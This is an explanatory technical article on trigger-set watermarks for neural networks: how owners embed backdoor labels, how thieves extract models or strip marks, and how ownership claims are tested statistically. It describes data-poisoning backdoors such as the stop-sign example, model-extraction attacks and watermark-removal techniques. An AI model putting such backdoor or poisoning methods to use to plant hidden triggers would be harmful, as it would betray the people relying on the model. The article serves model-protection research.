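# Trigger-set watermarks for deep networks: embedding, the rate of false labels, accuracy and statistical verification

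## What a trigger-set watermark is and what it is meant to prove

A trigger-set watermark is a secret list of inputs for which a neural network has learned to return labels chosen by its owner. If someone else's model returns the same labels for those inputs far more often than chance would explain, the owner has evidence that the model derives from the original. The method is a branch of digital watermarking, the older practice of hiding a mark in a photograph, film or recording so that its owner can recognise copies.

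### The owner's problem

Training a good network takes data, computing power and skilled staff, while copying one takes far less. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) consider a company that sells trained networks and worries that its customers will share or resell them. A network can also leak through malware or a dishonest employee. Whoever gets the file can run it behind their own online service, where outsiders can send inputs and read the answers but cannot inspect the network itself.

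A thief can copy a model without having its file. In model extraction, the thief sends many inputs to somebody's model, collects the answers and trains a new model, called a surrogate, on them. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied a simple digit-recognition model from Amazon's machine-learning service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three AI laboratories of extracting over 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October, the company had early evidence that new defences had cut the harvested data by around 90 to 99%, according to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026).

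To show that a model behind such a service is a copy, the owner needs inputs on which a copy agrees with the original but an independent model, one not derived from the original, does not. Testing a suspect model on these inputs, using only its answers, is called black-box verification. Ordinary inputs are unsuitable because any two accurate models will agree on them, as Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) point out in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*. Comparing checksums of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) requires access to the parameters, and a little further training changes every checksum.

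### The backdoor

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed set of classes. For example, a company might have a classifier that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, including automobile, frog and ship. The classifier's training accuracy is the share of the training photographs that it labels correctly. Its test accuracy, which is the figure that matters to customers, is the share it labels correctly among photographs that the company held back from training.

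A backdoor is a deliberate exception to that accuracy, and it began as a form of attack. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them to a self-driving car's training data, labelled "speed limit sign". The trained model reads ordinary signs correctly, but a yellow sticky note on a stop sign is enough to make the car drive through it.

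Adi and colleagues put the same weakness to the owner's use. Write f(x) for the correct label of an input x, M(x) for the model's answer, T for the secret inputs and t(x) for the label that the owner has assigned to each of them, where t(x) is never the correct one. The model M carries the backdoor if two conditions hold:

- for inputs outside T, M(x) differs from f(x) with probability at most ε;
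- for inputs in T, M(x) differs from t(x) with probability at most ε.

A trigger set consists of secret inputs and the labels assigned to them. A false label is one deliberately chosen to differ from the correct label. A model's trigger accuracy is the share of the trigger set on which it returns the assigned label. The model has to return false labels on the trigger set about as reliably as it returns correct labels on ordinary inputs.

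Adi and colleagues built their own trigger set from 100 abstract pictures, assigning each a class at random. One was labeled "automobile". An abstract picture has no correct class, so these labels are "false" only in the loose sense that nothing supports them except the owner's random draw.

Suppose the company with the ten-class model does the same, and later finds a rival service that returns the drawn label for 97 of the 100 pictures. An independent model should match about 10. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* that the owner drew each label uniformly and without regard to the suspect, so any answer the suspect gives has a one in ten chance of matching. This is true even of a model that gives every picture the same label. If the draws are independent, the chance of 97 or more matches is below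 one in 10⁹¹. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, Adi and colleagues' unmarked network matched 7 of the 100 labels and their marked networks matched all of them. On a similar collection with 100 classes, the unmarked network matched one.

### Why a network can hold such exceptions

A model can learn 100 arbitrary labels for meaningless pictures and still sort photographs properly because it has spare capacity. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one and trained ordinary image networks on the result, with the usual settings. One network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing, because the random labels had no pattern to learn. When trained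 on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, and it labelled 85.75% of the test photographs correctly.

They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can represent any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, so 3,272 parameters are enough for 100 abstract pictures of that size. That is about 0.2% of the number in the experiment's network. The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, and the evidence that training finds them is experimental.

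A watermarked model has to learn the task while memorising the exceptions, so the most relevant of these experiments are those in which Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. With a trigger set, the share of false labels is at the very low end of that range. Watermarking relies on the fact that a perfect fit to the training data does so little harm elsewhere, but it doesn't require knowing why. The reason is still debated, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses it.

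Embedding a mark depends on how the model is trained as well as on its capacity. Poursiami and colleagues tested the method on hyperdimensional classifiers, lightweight models that represent each class by one long vector. The simplest version adds up the training examples of each class once. With 50 triggers, or 1% of the training data, it gave the assigned label to an average of 3.0 to 7.7 of them, no better than chance. Two versions with vectors of the same length, which go over the data repeatedly and correct their mistakes, gave the assigned label to nearly all 50. A model learns these labels when training keeps correcting its remaining errors, as the training of deep networks does.

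### Three algorithms and four requirements

Adi and colleagues describe a watermarking scheme as three algorithms. KeyGen generates a marking key and a verification key. The marking key is essentially the trigger set, and the verification key is a set of commitments to it, which are cryptographic values the owner publishes to fix the trigger set at a certain date without revealing it. Mark takes a model and the marking key and produces a model with the backdoor, either by training a finished network further or by training from scratch. Verify takes both keys and a suspect model and outputs yes or no. It checks that the assigned labels are wrong, that the trigger set matches the commitments, and that the suspect model returns the assigned label for all but a small share of the triggers.

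That share is the tolerated error rate, e. In this scheme it equals the ε of the backdoor definition, which ties it to the model's ordinary accuracy. Adi and colleagues' ten-class network, watermarked while being trained from scratch, had a test accuracy of 93.81%, so ε could not be much below 0.062. If e is 0.07, a suspect model may fail to give the assigned label for up to seven of the 100 abstract pictures. The rival service missed three, so Verify accepts the claim.

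Whoever runs Verify sees the trigger set, and a dishonest verifier could use it to remove the watermark by further training. The basic scheme therefore needs a verifier whom both sides trust.

A scheme must also meet four requirements. Preserved function means the marked model is as accurate at its ordinary task as an unmarked one. Non-trivial ownership means that even someone with full knowledge of the method cannot prepare keys in advance that would let them claim models they have never seen. Unremovability means a thief who knows the mark exists and how the method works cannot remove it and keep an accurate model. Unforgeability means someone who has only the public verification key cannot convince a third party that the model is theirs.

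Adi and colleagues proved that their construction satisfies all four, given a sound commitment scheme and a "strong" backdoor. A backdoor is strong if an attacker can remove it only with enough time to train an equally accurate model from an arbitrary starting point. The proof that the watermark is unremovable therefore depends on the assumption that the backdoor is unremovable in this sense. Only experiments can show whether real networks hold backdoors of that strength.

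Passing Verify is evidence against the null hypothesis that the suspect model is independent of the trigger set. It does not prove theft, since a licensed customer's copy would also pass. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) note in *DAWN* that a person with access to two models can look for inputs on which they disagree and present one model's answers as a "watermark", which is why the date of the commitment matters. Adi and colleagues also ask how much a thief may change a model before it stops being the owner's. They give no theoretical answer, but in practice they accept the ownership claim as long as the model is still accurate on both the ordinary test set and the trigger set.

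### Where the idea came from

The first watermark for a deep network did not use triggers. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) wrote a string of bits into the weights of one layer. They added a penalty to training that adjusted the layer's averaged weights so that multiplying them by a secret matrix gives one number per bit, and the sign of each number encodes the bit. Test error on CIFAR-10 was 7.97% with a 256-bit watermark and 8.04% without it. But reading the watermark requires access to the weights, and the operator of a plagiarised service is unlikely to publish them, as Marc Stoecklin of IBM remarked in VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage*.

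Le Merrer and colleagues designed a watermark that can be checked without access to the model's weights. They altered training images very slightly so that each lay close to the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another. Some of the altered images fooled the model and some did not. They then trained the model a little further until it labelled all of them correctly, which moved the boundary in places that only the owner knew. The images keep their true labels in this scheme. They also considered picking arbitrary inputs and changing their labels, but rejected this because they expected it to damage the model's accuracy.

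Adi and colleagues adopted that alternative a year later, and the damage did not appear. Their ten-class network scored 93.42% without the mark and 93.81% with it. They doubted the boundary method because nobody knew under what conditions such altered images carry over from one model to another. The boundary method also yields weaker evidence per query. Le Merrer and colleagues assumed that an unrelated model has a one-in-two chance of matching each label, because only two classes are likely near a boundary. If the labels are drawn at random from ten classes, that chance is one in ten.

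In the same year, a team at IBM published a backdoor watermark in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Molloy, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). According to *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025), the team tried three kinds of trigger: images stamped with text, images with added noise, and images from outside the model's task. A stamped photograph of a car still has a correct label, so the owner's label for it is false in the strict sense. Other researchers have since applied the idea to language models (*R-CoT*, 2026) and to models that steer robots (*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026).

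### Two settings, and two meanings of "rate of false labels"

In all of these schemes the owner trains the marked model, and anyone who copies the model file also copies the mark. The mark often does not survive model extraction, in which a thief trains a surrogate on the marked model's answers. When Poursiami and colleagues tested this, the surrogates could do much of what the original models did, but the mark was gone in every type of model they tried. The surrogates were trained on answers to ordinary inputs, which did not include the secret pictures, so the labels for those pictures never reached the training data.

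DAWN, the system that Szyller and colleagues built, deals with this by putting the watermark in the model's answers. It leaves the owner's model unchanged and adds a component in front that replaces under 0.5% of the answers with false ones, using a secret key to determine which inputs get them. A client who trains a surrogate on the answers also trains it on the false labels, and so embeds the watermark. Because each client sends different inputs, each gets a different trigger set, which the owner can use to identify the account behind a copy. The owner gives up a good deal of control, because the triggers have to come from whatever inputs clients send and the thief decides how to train the surrogate. The approach also doesn't work against a thief who keeps the surrogate for private use.

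"Rate of false labels" means something different in each setting. When the owner trains the model, it means trigger exposure, which is the number of trigger examples, counting repeats, as a share of the clean training examples. Adi and colleagues added two triggers to every batch of 100 training photographs, an exposure of 2%. One pass through the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 therefore includes 1,000 trigger examples, with each abstract trigger picture shown ten times. Customers see the false labels only if they happen to submit one of these secret pictures.

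When a service marks its answers, the rate of false labels, r, is the expected share of answers that are deliberately false. At r = 0.2%, a thief who sends 50,000 photographs collects about 100 false labels, the same as the number of abstract pictures. An honest client who sends 1,000 photographs gets about two false labels, because Szyller and colleagues' system does not try to tell thieves from customers and so applies the same rate to everyone.

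## How the mark is embedded: the secret inputs, their labels and the training

Adi and colleagues used 100 abstract pictures as triggers, but an owner can use almost any input. The inputs and their labels together determine what the network has to learn. If 100 pictures have nothing in common and each has its own random label, the network must memorise 100 exceptions, but if they share a visible feature and a single label, it can learn one rule, such as "anything with this logo is an airplane", and apply it to pictures it has never seen. Many of the practical differences between trigger sets depend on which of these the network has done.

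### The secret inputs

A network can learn trigger images from outside the task as separate exceptions or as a single rule, depending on their labels. Adi and colleagues' pictures are exceptions, because they labelled each one separately at random. The IBM team that published a backdoor watermark in the same year also used outside images, but gave them all the same label. Namba and Sakuma (2019), in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, rebuilt that version for CIFAR-10 with thousands of handwritten 1s, all labelled "airplane". A network can learn that label as a rule about the digit's shape. Outside images interfere very little with the ordinary task, since customers of a photograph classifier have no reason to submit abstract art or handwritten digits.

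Such triggers look out of place, so someone running a stolen model can screen incoming queries and tamper with the odd ones. Namba and Sakuma built a screen from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs reconstructs unfamiliar pictures badly, so the screen flags queries with a large reconstruction error. It also flags a query if the classifier's answer changes a lot when it is given the reconstruction instead of the original. With each test set to flag about 5% of ordinary photographs, the screen caught 27% of the handwritten 1s on CIFAR-10 and at least 98% of the photographs with a logo, a word or added noise.

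Stamping a logo or word on ordinary photographs forces the network to learn a rule, because the photographs have only the stamp in common. This takes many examples. Namba and Sakuma used about as many stamped photographs as there were training photographs not already labeled as airplanes. The owner then has an unlimited supply of triggers, since any new photograph becomes one when stamped. But the whole mark depends on a single feature, so a thief can reconstruct the stamp by searching for a small change that sends every input to the same class, then train the network to ignore it.

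The stamp must also not change what the picture means. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, 2020) give the example of a horizontal line near the top of a handwritten 1. The line makes the digit look like a 7, so a model that was never trained on the mark may still classify it as a 7. Added noise works much like a stamp, and the IBM team gave all its noisy photographs one label.

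The triggers that Le Merrer and colleagues place beside the decision boundary require only small corrections to it. To make one, they take a training image x and move every pixel by a small fixed amount η in whichever direction raises the model's error:

x* = x + η · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the training loss, a measure of the model's error, and ∇ₓJ is the rate at which J changes with each pixel. This step pushes half of the triggers across the boundary, so that the model classifies a handwritten 2 as a 9, for example. The other half stay on the correct side and keep the boundary from moving far when further training corrects the misclassified ones.

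Namba and Sakuma object that this is the same procedure as adversarial training, which developers commonly use to improve their models. A model trained that way could also label these triggers correctly, even if it was not derived from the owner's model.

Namba and Sakuma's triggers are ordinary training photographs with only the label changed, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". A thief who screens queries sees only normal photographs. The network has to memorise each trigger as an exception, because thousands of similar photographs have the correct label. *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of trigger and first removes the relabelled photographs from the clean training data, so that the network isn't trained on the same photograph with two different labels.

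The numbers of triggers in Namba and Sakuma's CIFAR-10 experiments, next to 45,000 clean photographs, show how differently rules and exceptions behave:

| Trigger | Labels | What the network learns | Number used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s | All "airplane" | A rule about a shape | 6,742 |
| Photographs with a logo or word | All "airplane" | A rule about the stamp | 40,478 |
| Photographs with added noise | All "airplane" | A rule about noise | 40,478 |
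| Images near the decision boundary | The true labels | Small corrections to the boundary | 30 |
| Pictures of pure noise | Random | Isolated exceptions | 30 |
| Unmodified photographs | Random wrong labels | Isolated exceptions | 30 |

Trigger sets are kept small partly out of necessity. When Namba and Sakuma used more pure-noise or near-boundary triggers, the network overfitted to them and its test accuracy fell.

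Some recent designs make the secret inputs by combining the task's own images according to a rule. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shrinks photographs from four classes to a quarter of their size and tiles them into one picture. To choose the classes, it computes the average features of every class, sorts these averages into four clusters and takes the class nearest the centre of each cluster, so that the tiles cover a broad range of the features the network has learned. The network learns to assign the owner's label to this combination, and it needs its ordinary features to recognise the tiles.

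Any of these marks that uses false labels may make a model easier to fool. *Reliable Model Watermarking* argues that even trigger sets with random labels leave shortcuts in the model. An attacker can search for these shortcuts to make the model misclassify inputs, and succeeds much more often than against an unmarked model.

### The labels

A single target class suits stamped, noisy and tiled pictures, because the network can then learn a rule. The owner has to choose the class carefully, since an unmarked model may already assign it to many of the triggers. If an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies most handwritten 1s as "airplane", a match on those pictures is no evidence of copying. Yang and colleagues therefore run their triggers through an unmarked model, average the probabilities it gives to each class, and pick the class with the lowest average.

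When each trigger's label is chosen independently at random, there is no rule to learn. Random labels also limit the damage when the owner has to reveal part of the trigger set, for example in court. Revealing one stamped photograph discloses the stamp, but Adi and colleagues point out that revealing some of their pictures and labels discloses nothing about the others.

For an abstract picture, owners can draw the random label from any class. For a photograph from the task, Kim and colleagues draw only from the wrong classes. An independent model can match such a label only by misclassifying the photograph, and with ten classes each mistake has a one in nine chance of matching. If the model labels 93% of these photographs correctly, it matches the owner's labels on about 0.07 ÷ 9, or 0.8%, of them.

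Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, compared a fixed wrong label with random labels on 250 rotated CIFAR-10 photographs from one class. Both gave a trigger accuracy above 92%, but the fixed label lowered test accuracy by about 11 percentage points and the random labels by about 2. One likely reason is that when every rotated picture of a class has the same wrong label, the network learns a rule that it also applies to upright pictures.

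Hu and colleagues explain the cost differently, by the amount of information that a label can carry. Write Ŷ for the model's answer, Y for the correct label and Y_w for the owner's label, and let I measure how much one of them reveals about another. They prove that

I(Ŷ; Y_w | Y) ≤ log C − I(Ŷ; Y)

where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, log₂ C is 3.32 bits. The more of this the model spends on the correct class, the less remains for the owner's label. The bound is an average over whatever inputs the owner has in mind, so it does not rule out a mark on 100 secret pictures, where the model gives up the correct answer on those pictures alone. It matters when ordinary inputs resemble the triggers so closely that the network treats them alike.

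Hu and colleagues' own design needs no false label in the top answer. It uses the probabilities that many services return for several classes, so it doesn't work on a service that returns a single label. The owner gives every trigger a secret bit, 0 or 1. To read the bit, the owner sets aside the model's top answer, divides the remaining classes into two groups with a secret key, and compares the groups' average probabilities.

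Poursiami and colleagues generate the whole trigger set from a secret key, including a pseudorandom label for each input. The inputs are patterns of simple geometric shapes for image tasks and random vectors for sensor and speech data. The same key always produces the same trigger set, so the owner can store just the key, and can commit to it by publishing a timestamped hash, a short fingerprint of the key. The labels can then be treated as independent random draws, provided the owner did not try many keys and keep a convenient one.

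### The joint loss and trigger exposure

Training has to fit one network to the clean labels and the trigger labels at once. Hu and colleagues write the usual objective as a sum, which training makes as small as possible:

L = L_clean + λ · L_trigger

L_clean is the average loss over the clean examples, and L_trigger is the average loss over the trigger set. The loss for one example is normally the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the desired label. This loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The weight λ sets how much the trigger loss counts relative to the clean loss.

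Because both terms are averages, each example in a small trigger set gets a lot of weight. With 50,000 clean photographs and 100 triggers, λ = 1 makes each trigger count as much as 500 photographs. The basic version of Kim and colleagues' method adds the two averages, so its weighting is roughly the same.

Other owners never set λ. They mix copies of the triggers into the training data and train as usual, and the number of copies does the same job. Suppose there are N clean examples and K triggers, and each trigger appears R times. The average loss over the whole collection is then proportional to

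L_clean + (KR / N) · L_trigger

so λ equals KR/N, which is the trigger exposure. An exposure of 1% amounts to λ = 0.01. In their comparison of fixed and random labels, Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which corresponds to an exposure of 10%.

To reach a chosen exposure ρ, Poursiami and colleagues repeat every trigger

R = max(1, ⌈ρN / K⌉)

times, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Take N = 50,000 clean examples, K = 50 triggers and ρ = 1%. The owner needs ρN = 500 trigger examples, and 500 ÷ 50 gives R = 10. The network trains on 50,500 examples in all.

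Rounding up can make the real exposure higher than the nominal one. Poursiami and colleagues trained their models of handwritten digits on 43,200 clean images, 72% of the standard training set. With 50 triggers and ρ = 1%, each trigger should appear 8.64 times, so R is 9 and the real exposure is 450 ÷ 43,200, or 1.04%. The gap grows when the trigger set is large and ρ is very small. With 100 triggers, 50,000 clean examples and ρ = 0.1%, each trigger should appear 0.5 times. Rounding up to one appearance makes the real exposure 0.2%, twice what the owner chose.

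### The procedure of Adi and colleagues

Adi and colleagues control the exposure batch by batch. Networks learn from small batches of examples, adjusting their parameters after each one, and the procedure adds triggers to every batch:

1. Collect 100 abstract images and draw a class at random for each.
2. Take a batch of 100 training photographs, pick two of the trigger images and append them, making 102 examples.
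3. Compute the cross-entropy loss on all 102 and adjust the parameters to reduce it.
4. Go through the training photographs in this way 60 times. Start with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.1 and divide it by ten after every 20 passes.

The network was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. The 60 passes of training used each CIFAR-10 photograph 60 times and each trigger about 600 times. The 2% exposure corresponds to a λ of 0.02 in the joint loss. Training on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, used batches of 256 and 30 passes. If those batches also included two triggers each, the exposure was about 0.8%, and the network still learned all 100 labels.

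Adi and colleagues also tried four and eight triggers per batch, but two gave the best results. They suggest that batch normalisation, which rescales each feature inside the network by its average and spread, may explain this. During training, the network computes these figures from the current batch and keeps a running estimate of them, which it uses after training. Abstract pictures have unusual features, so a batch with many of them shifts the figures away from those of ordinary photographs. Eight triggers make up 7.4% of a batch of 108, while two make up 2% of a batch of 102. They thought the extra triggers had too much influence on training and slowed it down, but they report no experiment that separates the effect of batch normalisation from that of showing the network more triggers.

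The same procedure works on a network that has already finished training. The owner continues training it with batches that include triggers, so a company that already has a model to protect doesn't have to repeat the whole training run. Both routes led to 100% trigger accuracy. A mark embedded from scratch survived later retraining at least as well, and often much better, so Adi and colleagues used that route for the rest of their experiments.

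### Storing the mark in large weights

In preliminary experiments, Namba and Sakuma found that a thief could quickly erase the memorised labels of relabelled photographs from a network by training it a little further or by pruning it (setting the smallest weights to zero). They reasoned that these labels depended on many small weights, and designed exponential weighting to make them depend on large ones instead.

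The owner first trains the network normally on clean data. Then every weight θᵢ in a layer is replaced, in the network's calculations, by

θᵢ · exp(β|θᵢ|) / maxⱼ exp(β|θⱼ|)

where β controls the strength of the effect and the maximum runs over all weights in the layer. The largest weight stays as it was and the others shrink, the small ones most of all. With β = 2, the value that Namba and Sakuma used, a layer whose largest weight is 1.0 turns a weight of 0.1 into about 0.017. The large weight was ten times the small one and is now about 60 times as large. The owner then trains again on the clean data together with 30 relabelled photographs. Small weights now contribute almost nothing, so the network has to fit the photographs with large ones, which pruning leaves alone.

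### Why copying through queries loses the mark

Exponential weighting protects a mark inside a stolen file. A thief who trains a surrogate on the model's answers never takes the weights at all, and here the trouble lies in what those answers reveal. Jia and colleagues show this with a network small enough to work out by hand. Its inputs are two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is 1 if their sum exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The owner wants the network to answer 1 whenever x₂ is −1, a value that never occurs in the task. Write R(z) for the larger of z and 0, the operation that most networks apply at each neuron. The marked network answers 1 when

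R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

is positive. For ordinary inputs this simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is correct. At x₂ = −1 it equals x₁, so the answer is 1, as the owner intended.

A thief queries the network with ordinary inputs and trains a copy with the same structure. Jia and colleagues obtained a copy that computes 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1 on ordinary inputs, very close to the original. At x₂ = −1, the copy's neurons for x₂ output zero, so the result is at most −0.04. The copy therefore outputs 0 and does not carry the mark.

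The neuron that carries the mark, R(x₂ + 2), also contributes to every ordinary answer, but sharing a neuron with the task is not enough to preserve the mark. The ordinary answers don't show how that neuron behaves at x₂ = −1, so the thief's model is not trained to reproduce that behaviour.

In larger networks, the mark and the task often use separate neurons. Jia and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden neurons on handwritten digits and marked it using digits with a white square of 3 by 3 pixels stamped in the corner. The stamped digits activated different neurons from ordinary digits, and fewer of them, probably because a square is easier to recognise than a digit. Yang and colleagues found the same separation when they used abstract pictures to mark a deeper network trained on photographs.

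### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues' remedy is to make the network represent triggers and ordinary inputs alike, so that a thief who copies its behaviour on ordinary inputs copies its behaviour on the triggers too. They measure the likeness with the soft nearest neighbour loss. Take N examples that belong to two groups, the triggers and genuine members of the target class. Let xᵢ be the features that some layer of the network computes for example i. The loss is

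SNNL = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln(Aᵢ / Bᵢ)

- Aᵢ is the sum of exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / τ) over all other examples j in the same group as i.
- Bᵢ is the sum of exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / τ) over all other examples k in either group.

Each term is close to 1 for a near neighbour and close to 0 for a distant one. The ratio Aᵢ/Bᵢ is therefore roughly the share of an example's near neighbours that come from its own group. The temperature τ sets how close a neighbour must be to count as near.

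Suppose there are two triggers and two genuine airplanes. If the triggers lie close together and far from the airplanes, almost all of the nearness comes from within each group. The ratios are about 1 and the loss is about 0. If all four lie at equal distances from one another, each has one neighbour from its own group out of three. The ratios are 1/3 and the loss is ln 3, or about 1.10. A high loss means that the groups are mixed, which is what the owner wants, so the training objective subtracts it:

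L = L_clean − κ · Σ SNNL

The sum runs over the network's layers, each with its own temperature, and κ sets how strongly training encourages mixing. A larger κ makes the mark more durable but the model less accurate.

To build the triggers, the owner picks a source class and a target class that do not resemble each other and stamps a small pattern on images of the source class. The owner places the pattern where the soft nearest neighbour loss is most sensitive to changes in the image. The owner can then alter the images slightly so that an unmarked model is less likely to choose the target class and the mixing becomes easier.

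Training alternates between several ordinary batches, with κ set to zero, and one mixed batch of triggers and genuine members of the target class, all labelled as the target class. The mixing term applies only to the mixed batch. The temperatures adjust automatically during training, so the owner need not tune them.

Mixing is harder in residual networks such as ResNet-18, which add the input of each block of layers to its output. Jia and colleagues suggest that a stamped 1 and a genuine 9 share almost no features, and that the added input preserves their differences through the network. Forcing the model to represent them similarly can make it confuse genuine 1s with genuine 9s. For these networks, the team used trigger images from outside the task, such as house numbers for a CIFAR-10 model.

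The method is also sensitive to its settings. On CIFAR-10, before anyone had tried to copy it, Jia and colleagues' marked ResNet-18 gave the owner's label for only about 26% more of the triggers than an unmarked network did. Kim and colleagues measured a trigger accuracy of about 27% on the same dataset. Yet *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.88% for the same method, dataset and type of network. Jia and colleagues found that the pair of classes, the proportion of triggers and the choice of images to stamp all made a large difference.

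Yang and colleagues pursue the same goal by adding a term to the loss that acts on the network's output. The term pulls each example's output towards the average for its class and pushes it away from the averages of other classes until it is a set distance from them. Tiled pictures count as members of the target class, so training moves their outputs closer to those of its genuine members. The owner then trains a trial surrogate and keeps only the triggers to which the marked model and the surrogate both assign the owner's label and an unmarked model does not.

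### Wider margins around each trigger

When Kim and colleagues trained a network with the plain joint loss, the relabelled photographs ended up as outliers close to the decision boundary. A surrogate's boundary is in a slightly different place, and that difference was enough for the surrogate to assign the photographs to their true classes.

Their margin-based method requires the owner's label to hold throughout a small neighbourhood of each trigger. In the joint loss, they replace the loss at the trigger x with the worst loss that any small change δ can produce:

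L_trigger = average over triggers of max ℓ(x + δ, y′), for all δ no larger than η

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss for one example and y′ is the owner's label. To find the worst δ, the training program starts with δ at zero and takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, shrinking δ to the permitted size whenever it grows too large. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss at the resulting δ.

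In a small synthetic example, this moved a trigger in the network's internal features away from the edge and among the genuine members of the class the owner had chosen. A surrogate that learns to recognise those members then tends to include the trigger too. Training is slower, because every step of the search needs an extra pass through the network. Unlike entangled watermarks, the method needs no stamp and works with unmodified photographs.

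### Class-feature watermarks

Xiao and colleagues use entanglement in a current design, class-feature watermarks, but change what the network has to learn. The owner collects images from many classes outside the task and gives them all one label, as though they formed a class of their own. For CIFAR-10, the trigger set has 100 to 150 images, or 0.2 to 0.3% of the size of the training data. This design avoids giving different labels to a stamped photograph and the same photograph without the stamp. Those different labels force the decision boundary to run between the two, and a thief who knows this can look for the boundary close to ordinary photographs and disturb it there.

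The network has to learn an artificial category whose images share no stamp. An unmarked network should spread these images over many classes, which the owner can check with a pre-trained model. The check matters because images very unlike the task's inputs can produce false matches. Xiao and colleagues therefore score the similarity between the triggers and the task's inputs from 0 to 1, and allow an ownership claim only if the score is above 0.98.

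Embedding takes two stages. The owner first trains the model on clean examples and triggers together, as in the plain joint loss. The owner then trains it further with the objective

L = L_base − λ₁ · S + λ₂ · D

where L_base preserves the model's answers on the task and on the triggers.

The entanglement term S replaces the soft nearest neighbour loss. At each of the later layers, the training program separately averages the features of the triggers and of the clean examples, then computes the cosine of the angle between the two averages. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. S is the sum of the absolute values of these cosines. Xiao and colleagues support this choice by proving that, for linear models, the copy cannot reproduce the model's answers on the triggers if the thief's queries produce representations perpendicular to those of the triggers.

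D measures how far apart each pair of triggers lies along the directions in which the features of clean examples vary most. When a thief copies the model, the copying distorts the features mostly along these directions, and the distortion could scatter the triggers over different classes. Making D small means that the triggers move as a group.

The two terms have opposite effects on entanglement. On CIFAR-10, the first stage alone gave an entanglement score of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding only S raised it to 0.92, while adding only D lowered it to 0.04. With both terms the score was 0.75, and the triggers' spread along the critical directions fell from 3.98 to 0.08. Xiao and colleagues also tried the soft nearest neighbour loss in place of S. It reached a score of 0.85 but lowered test accuracy by more than three percentage points, compared with under half a point for S. They attribute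 the difference to the older method's temperature, which has to be adjusted along with the network and makes it hard to balance entanglement against accuracy.

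## How an ownership claim is tested statistically

Entanglement and wider margins make a copy more likely to return the owner's labels. An independent model also returns a few of them by chance, so an ownership claim succeeds only if the suspect model's number of matches would be very unlikely under the null hypothesis that the model is independent of the trigger set.

### Counting matches

Suppose there are K triggers and C classes, and the suspect model returns the owner's label for M of the triggers. If an independent model matches each label with probability 1/C, and one match makes another no more likely, the probability of at least m matches is

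P(M ≥ m) = Σ (K choose j) · (1/C)^j · (1 − 1/C)^(K − j), summed over j from m to K

Each term is the probability of exactly j matches, which is the number of ways to choose j of the K triggers times the probability that those j match and the rest do not. The sum is the upper tail of the binomial distribution.

The p-value is the probability that an independent model would produce at least as many matches as the number m that the owner observed. The owner or the judge fixes a significance level in advance, such as 1%. The threshold is the smallest number of matches whose p-value falls below this level. The false positive rate is the share of independent models that reach the threshold, and the power is the share of copies that reach it.

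With 50 triggers and ten classes, an independent model matches five labels on average. It has a 2.45% chance of matching ten or more and a 0.935% chance of matching 11 or more, so the threshold at the 1% level is 11. At the 0.1% level, the threshold is 14 matches, which has a p-value of 0.029%, because the p-value for 13 is 0.1005%, just above the limit. The number of matches is always whole, so the actual false positive rate can be well below the nominal level.

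A p-value is the probability that an independent model would match the trigger labels at least as well as the suspect did, not the probability that the suspect is innocent. If an owner tests 1,000 services and only one is a copy, a test at the 1% level will wrongly flag about ten independent services, so most of the accusations would be false.

Power depends on how much of the mark the copy has kept. If a copy returns the owner's label for each of 50 triggers with probability 0.4, it reaches 14 matches about 97% of the time. So a copy that has lost more than half of the mark can still fail to escape a test with a false positive rate of 0.029%. Below that the power drops quickly, and a larger trigger set helps a good deal:

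| Chance that the copy matches each trigger | Power with 50 triggers (threshold 14) | Power with 100 triggers (threshold 21) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 44% |

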